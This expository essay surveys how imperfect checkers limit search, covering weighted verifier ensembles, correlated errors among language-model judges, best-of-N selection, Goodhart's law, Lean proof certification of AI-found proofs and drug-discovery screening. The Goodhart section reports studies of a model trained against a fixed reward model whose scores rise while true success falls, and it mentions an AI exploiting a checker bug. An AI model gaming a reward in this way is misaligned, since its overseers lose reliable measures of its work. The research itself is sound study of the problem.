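*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a system that combines 33 checkers, which are reward models and language-model judges. The checkers differ greatly in quality, and a plain average would give the bad ones as much influence as the good ones. Weaver instead estimates each checker's accuracy from how often pairs of checkers agree. If two checkers err independently, their rate of agreement depends only on their error rates and on the share of answers that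 are correct, which can be estimated from a few labelled questions. With enough pairs, Weaver can work out the error rates without knowing which answers are correct, and then give more weight to the more accurate checkers.

Weaver was tested on four sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with 100 answers to each question from Llama 3.3 70B. Majority voting picked a correct answer 72.2% of the time and Weaver 87.7%, while coverage was 91.9%. Weaver therefore reduced the gap between accuracy and coverage from about 20 points to 4. But correct answers to these questions were not really needles, because the first answer was correct 68.4% of the time. Weaver had more trouble with a harder set of competition problems, for which correct answers were much rarer.

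*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also found that the combined scores don't work equally well on every benchmark. Choosing the answer Weaver scored highest gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) but only about 43% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Picking an answer that a single random judge accepted did better on GPQA, at 46–49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on a selection of GPQA questions with a newer generator, so the result evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

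### Judges that make the same mistakes

Weaver's gains also shrank as it added more checkers, because their errors on hard questions overlapped. Overlapping errors are the main weakness of panels of judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined eight language-model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six judges. On average, a single judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. A judge with the same error rates on the physician's list would raise her chance of picking the working treatment from 0.1% to 0.18%.

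Could a majority vote among more judges make things worse? Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k judges accepts a correct answer and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Since a checker multiplies the odds by its true acceptance rate over its false acceptance rate, k judges have a lower precision ceiling than one judge exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

This happens when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For example, suppose each judge has a 75% chance of accepting the 60% of wrong answers that are plausible, and a 5% chance of accepting the other 40%. A single judge then accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because the majority always accepts the plausible ones. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the panel also accepts 90%. At a base rate of 40%, the panel's precision ceiling is therefore 50%,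 lower than the single judge's 56%.

An increase in false acceptances alone isn't enough. If each judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting any given correct answer, a large panel accepts all the correct answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. On MATH-500, nine judges accepted 5.2% more wrong answers and 2.6% more correct answers than one judge did. This lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, although the average hardly changed. On GPQA, nine judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one did, and the ceiling rose on 86% of the questions. With 64 candidates per question, the extra judges raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

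Another way to measure the overlap is to ask how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the effective number is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Adding judges can't raise the number of effective independent votes above 1/φ, where φ is the average correlation between judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and a larger panel of this kind could not exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such shared failure would be expected from independent judges. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some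 of these items also divide people, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

Accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help, since the errors of three Google models overlapped about as much. Adding weaker open models made the panel more independent but less accurate. A mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

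Clever weighting may not help either. In Kohli's experiments, standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve, even with access to the correct answers. Weaver did much better, perhaps because its checkers varied widely in quality, while Kohli's judges had fairly similar error rates. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that enough repeated comparisons can turn even a slight preference for correct answers into a reliable choice, but they assume the comparisons are independent. If a model picks a wrong answer because it has learned something false, repeating the comparison will usually give the same result.

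### Ranking instead of accepting

Many systems score every candidate and return the one with the highest score, rather than accepting or rejecting each one. This method, known as *best-of-N*, always produces an answer, and its success rate has a different limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that, as N grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest scores. A checker that is good on average will therefore do badly in a large search if many of the candidates it scores highest are wrong.

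Ranking candidates isn't clearly better or worse in general than accepting one that passes the checker. Dorner and colleagues find that drawing candidates until one passes is more accurate than best-of-N for the same computation, and that both reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation. On the software bugs in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, choosing the highest-scoring candidate beat every fixed threshold once there were at least two attempts, but in that test a search that accepted nothing counted as a failure and could not continue.

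Scores can also be too coarse to single out the best candidate. On a set of school mathematics problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that candidates tied for the top score in 56% of cases with two candidates and 93% with eight. Comparing candidates in pairs avoided most of these ties and kept recovering 77–80% of the possible gain.

For many questions, answers are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Then the natural measure of a checker is its *predictive validity* ρ, the correlation between its score and true quality. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof of what ρ is worth when both follow a normal distribution. Measure score P and quality G in standard deviations from their averages. Quality can then be split into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

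G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here Z is random and independent of the score, so it still averages zero when we choose the candidate with the highest P. The expected quality of that candidate is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. A checker with ρ = 0.5 gets half the expected gain of a perfect checker, which has ρ = 1.

A checker with ρ = 0.5 wastes most of the search. The best of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, but the one this checker chooses is on average only half as far above it, at 1.62. A perfect checker would achieve that with about 12 candidates. In very large searches, an imperfect checker needs roughly N^(1/ρ²) candidates, or N⁴ in this case, to match a perfect checker with N. At ordinary sizes, this formula considerably overstates the number needed. It gives about 20,000 candidates to match a perfect checker with 12, when about 1,000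 are enough.

When the distribution is not normal, ρ can be quite misleading. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments with small programs, a checker with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of the ideal gain. In another, language-model judges with a correlation of only 0.12 achieved 74%, because they were good at recognising the best candidates even though their scores were poor overall.

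### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. In a search, the regularity is the link between score and quality, and the pressure comes from choosing the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the mildest form of this problem, in which an estimate that is unbiased for a random candidate is too optimistic for the winner. The highest of 1,000 scores usually reflects a good deal of both quality and luck. In the normal case, the winner is therefore worse than its score suggests, but a larger search still finds better candidates.

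A larger search can produce a worse result when the checker makes rare but very large errors. An *artefact* is a wrong candidate that scores very well because of a flaw in the checker, such as a molecule that docking software wrongly predicts will bind tightly to a protein. Suppose the score equals true quality for 999 candidates in 1,000, and the other is an artefact of average quality that scores ten standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between score and quality is high, at 0.95, but an artefact will be chosen whenever the candidates include one. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is 1.5 standard deviations above average with ten candidates, 2.3 with 100, 1.2 with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

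*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) covers the general case, in which the score is quality plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, the link between score and quality weakens very slowly as scores rise. If extreme errors are much more common, as in a power law, the highest scores increasingly come from errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it reduces quality.

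The strong form can arise if the checker makes larger errors on bad candidates than on good ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law* (2025) constructs a case in which the highest possible score goes with the lowest possible quality. A similar pattern is plausible for language models, because a correct argument has to stick to the facts, while a wrong one can depart from them to be more persuasive.

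Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as they optimised a language model's answers against a fixed reward model, the reward model's scores kept rising, while scores from a stand-in for true quality peaked and then fell. Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced this in a setting where true quality is easy to compute. Each candidate was a short program made from six possible instructions, and its quality was the share of eight test cases it got right. A learned checker scored programs only by which instructions and pairs of instructions they contained. When the researchers chose the best candidate by running the programs, average quality rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. When they used the learned checker instead, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then dropped to 0.10, although the winning scores kept rising. In a richer set of about ten billion programs, quality levelled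 off instead of falling, so a decline isn't inevitable.

Training a generator on the checker's scores is riskier than using the scores to select among its answers, because training makes the generator produce more of whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the checker overrates. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model to write programs that a fixed reward model scored highly, its scores rose while its true success rate fell by 90%. When they regularly updated the reward model with real test results from a tenth of the programs, the true success rate was six times as high as with the fixed reward model. This requires checking some answers against the truth, which may be expensive or impossible outside programming.

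A more cautious rule, also discussed in *Embedded Agency*, is to choose at random from the top fraction of candidates instead of taking the one with the highest score. In the example with one artefact per 1,000 candidates, picking from the top 1% gives an artefact only 10% of the time, and the expected quality is 2.4 standard deviations however large the search is. The rule works well if many candidates are good, but if only one in 1,000 is useful, a random pick from the top 1% finds a useful one at most 10% of the time.

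## Proof search: a machine certifies what nobody can read

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. After four years of work, the twelve referees were only 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales concluded that a machine would have to settle the matter, and in 2003 he announced a project to check every step by computer, which he finished in 2014. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* traces the idea from Hales's project to Lean, which makes this kind of check much more practical.

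Referees who are 99% sure would do badly in a large search, for the same reason the physician's cheap test does. Proof software has a false acceptance rate so close to zero that its precision ceiling is practically 100%, even for proofs too long for anyone to read.

### How a small program checks a large proof

Lean works in two stages, as Xataka explains. First, a large program translates what the author wrote, including any shortcuts, into a minimal logical language. Then a small program called the *kernel* only checks the translated proof step by step.

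Suppose a library contains the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. To conclude that 17 is odd, a formal proof applies this theorem to 17 and supplies proofs that 17 is prime and that 17 is greater than 2. The kernel substitutes 17 for the variable, checks that the supplied proofs prove those two claims, and accepts the conclusion. The kernel would reject an attempt to show in the same way that 16 is odd, because the step requires a proof that 16 is prime and no such proof exists. A long proof consists of many such steps, each relying only on the axioms and on results that the kernel has already accepted.

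The kernel checks each step the same way, wherever it came from. A model can guess, take steps it could not justify, or fail a million times before it succeeds, and none of this makes a wrong proof more likely to pass. Ordinary software tests are less robust. The HumanEval results showed that a fixed set of tests can miss a far larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's.

### What the check leaves to trust

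A passed check means that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel works correctly. The user still has to trust the statement, the axioms and the kernel. Rute (2025) noted in *Checking large AI generated projects* that people usually ask whether a proof checks in Lean, passes a second checker and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. These questions don't cover whether the statement is correct or whether the AI exploited a bug.

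The statement is probably the easiest of these to get wrong, because the kernel has no access to what the user meant. In late 2025 Aristotle, a proof-search system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of a problem that Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems lists as number 124. The problem starts with several whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, all at least 3, that satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … ≥ 1

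For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is then whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. Aristotle's version counted 1 as a power of each base, since d⁰ = 1, which makes the problem much easier. The harder version, which Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li published in 1996, excludes 1 and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without 1, powers of even bases, for instance, could only add up to even numbers.

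Aristotle's proof was correct, and Erdős may have asked the easier question himself in a later paper, where his wording is ambiguous. But the proof did not address the 1996 conjecture, and a user could not have learned this from the kernel's verdict.

A much more prominent such dispute followed in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof contained hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean and passed checkers built by members of the Lean community. Mathematicians still disagreed about whether it answered the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

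The axioms are easier to inspect. Lean's three standard ones are uncontroversial in ordinary mathematics (one is a form of the axiom of choice), but an author can add more, and the kernel accepts any axiom without proof, even one that states the theorem itself. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so this is easy to catch if someone looks. In February 2026, while discussing numerical bounds for a project on prime numbers, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that someone had just pointed out to him that the code of one tool, LeanCert, introduced many axioms beyond the standard ones (Tao, 2026). Such axioms may well be true, but a theorem that uses them is only as reliable as whatever produced them.

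The kernel itself has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual precaution of running the proof through several kernels written in different programming languages. A false proof would have to get past all of them, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Separately written kernels share far fewer mistakes than panels of language models, which share many of theirs, as the previous section showed.

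### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function begins as the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex values of s for which the sum itself makes no sense. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. This would mean that the number of primes below x stays very close to a known estimate, with an error of roughly √x.

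On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. They worked on it for about six weeks (Techno-Science, 2026). Alpöge steered the search towards certain ideas, and Claude developed the arguments and took the lead near the end. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes at length from the note that Alpöge published with the proof. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for function fields, a related setting where a version of the hypothesis was already a theorem. Stepanov's method counts repeated zeros several times, according to their multiplicity, and the whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Ideas from a simpler case led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude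 suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, rather than a conventional paper. Reading the library at ten seconds per line for 2,000 hours a year would take about 24 years. Even then, the reader's approval would be weak evidence that the proof was correct. If each line had a one in a million chance of containing an error that the reader overlooked, the whole proof would have about a one in 24 million chance of being free of such errors.

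The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that most Lean projects build on.) IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their joint statement. The statement follows four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published on his blog eight days before the release.

Buzzard first asked whether the statement was correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have some value at every point, so the statement excludes 1 explicitly. Experts in Lean and in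 number theory had vetted the statement, and Alpöge had not written it, so he could not have adjusted it to suit his proof.

Dozens of people reported that the code compiled without errors and that they obtained the same exported proof file. According to Xataka, an isolated rebuild at MIT matched the file byte for byte.

It also had to prove that exact statement, not one that merely looked like it. A library could, for instance, define its own "zeta function" and prove something trivial about it. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that imported only Mathlib and contained only the statement. Two independent tools compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem and found them identical.

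The last risk is that the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's official kernel and independent ones written in other programming languages. One of these, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they never accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on an exported file that contains only data, so malicious code in Alpöge's library could not interfere with them. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

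Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks, which covered all five main theorems in the library. These theorems extend the result to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not to every function for which mathematicians have conjectured something similar. A few of his repeat checks were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but the finished ones had found no errors. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo replicated the checks and found no errors either.

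Before the certification, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put his confidence at 98 or 99%. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a newspaper report in which he also warned that one must make sure a Lean check "is proving the thing that you want it to be proving". The comparison with Mathlib addressed this concern. Sutherland later put the probability that anything was wrong at about zero.

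The certificate did not persuade everyone. A physics graduate student claimed on the day of the release to have found a flaw, and maintained after the joint statement that the code did not prove the hypothesis. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) describes how widely these claims spread among people sceptical of AI, although experts thought that everything had held up. A lay reader can't judge the mathematics, but she has much better evidence than which expert sounds more convincing. She can see that dozens of unconnected people ran the same check and got the same result, and with enough computing power she could run it herself.

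The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

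### A proof its author has not mastered

Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. In Mint (2026), he describes presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Maynard said in December that no human fully understood the proof. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

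Conrad had a particular reason to be upset. For months he had been reading a draft by his former student Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the same problem for almost 12 years without AI. They had planned about another year of work. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, also of Stanford, posted Masullo's unfinished 940-page manuscript online and asked other mathematicians to examine it. The manuscript aims to cover a broader family of functions than Alpöge's proof does and takes a completely different approach.

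The draft proof is unfinished, and Masullo himself said it was not ready for submission. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 contains a note reminding the author to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad nevertheless considered the argument credible and without major gaps. In late November mathematicians were still working through it, according to Understanding AI, and the reported problems remained unresolved.

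Conrad can explain Masullo's strategy and why he finds it promising, but he can't certify that it works. Alpöge can show that his own proof works, though he can't explain all of it. His is the better proof for someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, or who wants to build on it. Many published results assume the hypothesis, and that assumption is now proved.

### Short certificates

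Not every AI discovery in mathematics needs a machine to check it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. This map has determinant 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), undoes it. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

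By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Any counterexample over the complex numbers must send two different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. A reader can check one by multiplying out the Jacobian determinant, confirming that it is constant, and substituting the two points. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

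This is about as good as needle-in-a-haystack search can get, because the user can check the answer with some algebra, without a kernel or any trust in Anthropic. The difference in length comes largely from the kind of claim. A single example can refute a claim about all maps, but the Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros, so no list of examples could prove it. But checking the determinant doesn't explain why such a map exists or how someone might have thought of it, which is presumably why Tao thought the counterexample needed a digestion.

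### Ten lemmas without formal proofs

In early 2026, eleven mathematicians organised First Proof, a challenge in which models wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The organisers took ten lemmas (minor results that serve as steps towards larger ones) from their own unpublished papers and gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove them. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that five of the proofs from OpenAI's model appeared to be correct, as did six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Together the two systems at least partially solved as many as eight of the problems. The best public models had solved two in the organisers' own tests, and outside groups that combined several models solved one more.

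Those eight solutions came with what Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said they had learned from the round how hard it can be to check the results. The organisers were unusually well placed to judge, because they had already proved these lemmas themselves. For the second round they planned to pay anonymous reviewers. Litt warned that subtly wrong proofs may soon outnumber the people available to check them.

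Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that mathematicians have long relied on a "smell test" to judge proofs. People with poor mathematical judgement tend to write proofs with visible signs of trouble, so an experienced reader becomes suspicious long before finding the error. Readers also place some trust in a proof with a clear strategy, since a local mistake in it is probably repairable. Referees rely on this test because papers often run to more than a hundred pages and few people check every line. But a language model learns to produce text that looks like a correct proof. It can write flawlessly in the style of an expert while claiming that all odd numbers are prime. The smell test then fails, and the reader has to check every line.

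Formalisation solves this problem, but it used to take too long. Klowden and Tao estimate that translating a conventional proof into a formal one takes five to ten times as long as writing it did. Models have since made this much faster. Buzzard had a five-year grant to formalise the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a team of Claude agents did it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. If formalisation becomes routine, organisers of a challenge like First Proof could require a formal proof with every entry. They would then only need to check that each formal statement matches the lemma they had in mind, which is far less work than reading the proofs.

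### Generating, verifying and digesting

Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digesting a proof means working out which ideas make it succeed, which parts are routine, and where else the ideas might apply. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude generated the proof in about six weeks and the Lean community verified it in a day. Mathematicians have hardly begun to digest it. Rubinstein has published a draft explanation of the methods, but in December there was still no complete account that people could read.

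This matters more than usual here because hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis. In a March interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. On this view, learning that the hypothesis is true was less valuable than the mathematics needed to prove it, and the certificate shows only that it is true. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and reports that he compared the work to strip-mining. Buzzard was similarly unimpressed by the Fermat formalisation, which he said tells us nothing about mathematics.

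Mathematicians can therefore accept an answer they can't follow and use it as a fact in other arguments, but so far they can't use the ideas behind it.

That may well change. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem he had lingering doubts about. Johan Commelin led the team that did so. According to slides published by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called the software an assistant in "navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". A formal proof helps with this kind of work because anyone can delete a step or replace a long argument with a short one, and find out at once whether the proof still holds. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively. But nobody knows how much insight is in those 17 million lines, and a checker can't measure it.

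Litt considers a more extreme case in his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, which the First Proof results inspired. As Howlett describes it, Litt imagines a library, written by superintelligent AI systems, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians who entered it could never prove anything new. Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work", because their job would still be to understand mathematics. Borges's library is useless because its true books are lost among false ones. A perfect proof checker could remove the false proofs and leave something like Litt's library, but mathematicians would still have to decide which proofs to read first.

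### True but worthless

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) study this choice mathematically in *Flood and Harvest*. They illustrate the problem with a formula that combines Euler's identity, the golden ratio, the gamma function and the zeta function. A computer verified it immediately, but its impressive parts reduce to simple numbers, leaving 1 + 1 = 2. A script can produce any number of such theorems.

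In their model, valid statements are either valuable or trivial. A generator can use a perfect checker to test whether any statement is valid, but it receives only a growing stream of examples of valuable ones, which represents the mathematical literature. At each step the generator produces a new statement, and the question is what share of the valuable statements it will eventually find before they appear in the literature.

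The first theorem is that the checker doesn't help the generator learn what is valuable. Suppose two theories of what makes a result valuable both fit everything in the literature so far. The checker gives the same answers whichever theory is right, because it tests only validity. The generator therefore can't find out which theory to follow by querying the checker, however many times it does so, and has to learn what is valuable from examples.

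The checker does help in another way, by letting a generator list every valid statement, which covers everything valuable and includes nothing false. Li and colleagues prove that this combination is sometimes impossible without a checker. With the checker, the useless output is trivial rather than false, which is an improvement, but the amount of it doesn't fall.

How much trivia does a generator have to produce? Let α be the share of valuable statements that the literature eventually records. Li and colleagues construct a family of difficult cases in which a generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements can find at most α/2 of the valuable ones. It stays within what the literature will cover anyway, and the literature gets to half of those statements first. If the generator may produce trivial statements without limit, it can also reach everything that the literature never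 records, and the best possible share becomes

α/2 + (1 − α) = 1 − α/2

If the literature records 20% of what is valuable, the two limits are 10% and 90%. The trivial statements can also be rare, since about √N of them among the first N outputs are enough, or 1,000 in the first million.

That makes the flood sound more manageable than it is, since the reader still can't tell which 1,000 are trivial. The theorems also describe an infinitely long run against a worst-case stream of examples, so they don't predict how a real system would perform over a few years. And the model treats value as a yes or no, while mathematicians need to know which of two good theorems to read first. The first theorem depends little on these simplifications, however, because a checker that responds only to validity can't rank valid results by importance.

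In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event that mathematicians call "The Drop". Proof software can settle whether each result is correct, but people still have to work out which ones deserve the months it takes to digest a proof. This problem never arose with the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had long wanted a proof of that particular statement, but it is harder to avoid when a company publishes results in bulk.

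## Drug discovery: experiments as slow and imperfect checkers

Mathematicians certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day and are still working out what it teaches them. Drug developers have almost the opposite problem. Everyone agrees that a pill that stops lung scarring would be valuable, but nobody can tell whether a molecule will do that by looking at it or by reading an explanation of how it should work. Only patients' outcomes can show whether it does. Trials in patients are slow and very expensive, so developers first put candidates through a series of cheaper tests, each of which stands in for the next.

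### From computer score to patient

The cheapest test is *docking*, in which software tries to fit a molecule into a pocket on a protein and scores the fit. Docking doesn't require anyone to make the molecule first, so it can cover enormous catalogues. According to *vScreenML v2.0*, one chemical supplier offers to make about 29 billion different molecules on demand, while a conventional laboratory screen can handle only about 2 million compounds. Another laboratory method attaches a DNA barcode to each molecule and tests up to a billion of them in one pool, but many of its apparent hits are inactive when chemists make them without the barcode.

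A binding assay tests the real compound on the real protein, but a molecule that acts on a protein helps patients only if that protein matters to the disease. An animal study tests the compound against an illness, but it is informative only if the animal's illness resembles the human one. Three phases of human trials follow, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US Food and Drug Administration's typical sizes and durations for them.

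| Check | What it measures | What it stands in for | Scale and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | Computed fit to a protein | Real binding | Billions of molecules, none of them made |
| Binding assay | Action on the real protein | Effect on a living body | Up to about 2 million compounds |
| Animal study | Benefit and harm in animals | Benefit and harm in people | Depends on how fast animals breed and fall ill |
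| Phase 1 trial | Safety and dose | Safety in wider use | 20–100 people, several months |
| Phase 2 trial | Early signs of benefit, side effects | Benefit in a larger trial | Up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years |
| Phase 3 trial | Benefit over a placebo or existing drug | Benefit in ordinary use | 300–3,000 patients, 1–4 years |

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) puts the total cost of developing a drug at up to $2.6 billion and the time at up to 15 years. Human trials account for much of both. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million for the three phases of trials, including the cost of failed programmes and capital. At such prices, the break-even condition for Alexander's box is very hard to meet unless cheaper tests first remove most of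 the bad candidates.

Every drug that enters human trials has looked promising in cheaper, earlier tests. About 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3, so only 6–7% get through all three. Companies may have dropped some good drugs for commercial reasons, but the precision of the earlier tests is evidently low.

### What a test is worth

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) model this chain to explain why new drugs became more expensive to develop even as the tools for finding them improved. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. Yet during the 1980s and 1990s, for example, new methods multiplied the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800.

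Suppose the starting set contains A candidates that the regulator would approve if someone developed them fully, and U that it would not. Like any checker, each stage multiplies the odds by τ/f, its true acceptance rate over its false acceptance rate:

odds after all stages = A/U × τ₁/f₁ × τ₂/f₂ × τ₃/f₃ × …

The rates at each stage refer to the candidates that reach it. "True" and "false" refer to eventual approval, not the result of the next test, but companies mostly judge a test by whether the candidates it picks pass the next one. A docking score could predict the binding assay perfectly and still be useless if acting on the target protein does nothing for patients.

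The acceptance rates depend on how good the test is and how strict the company is. Scannell and Bosley give each candidate a normally distributed score Y and true utility R, with the predictive validity ρ as their correlation. A candidate passes if its score is at least y, and it is good if its utility is at least r. The share of passing candidates that are good is then

P(R ≥ r and Y ≥ y) / P(Y ≥ y)

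A stricter threshold requires more screening. To get one candidate from the top 1 in 10,000, a company has to screen about 10,000.

Suppose 1% of candidates are good, and the company uses a test with ρ = 0.4 and keeps the top 1 in 10,000. The test accepts 0.21% of the good candidates and 0.008% of the bad ones, so it is about 26 times as likely to accept a good candidate as a bad one. This improves the odds that a candidate is good from 1:99 to about 1:4, so 21% of the candidates the company keeps are good. The table gives this percentage for other tests and amounts of screening.

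| Predictive validity | Keep 1 in 10,000 | Keep 1 in 100,000 | Keep 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the result from 21% to 35%. With the old test, the company would have to screen a hundred times as many candidates to do as well. If ρ is only 0.1, screening a hundred times as many candidates barely improves the result.

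Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern across much of the range they examined. A change of 0.1 in predictive validity usually mattered more than a tenfold change in screening volume and could offset even a hundredfold change. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise, if they could measure it at all, but would see a tenfold increase in volume as a major advance.

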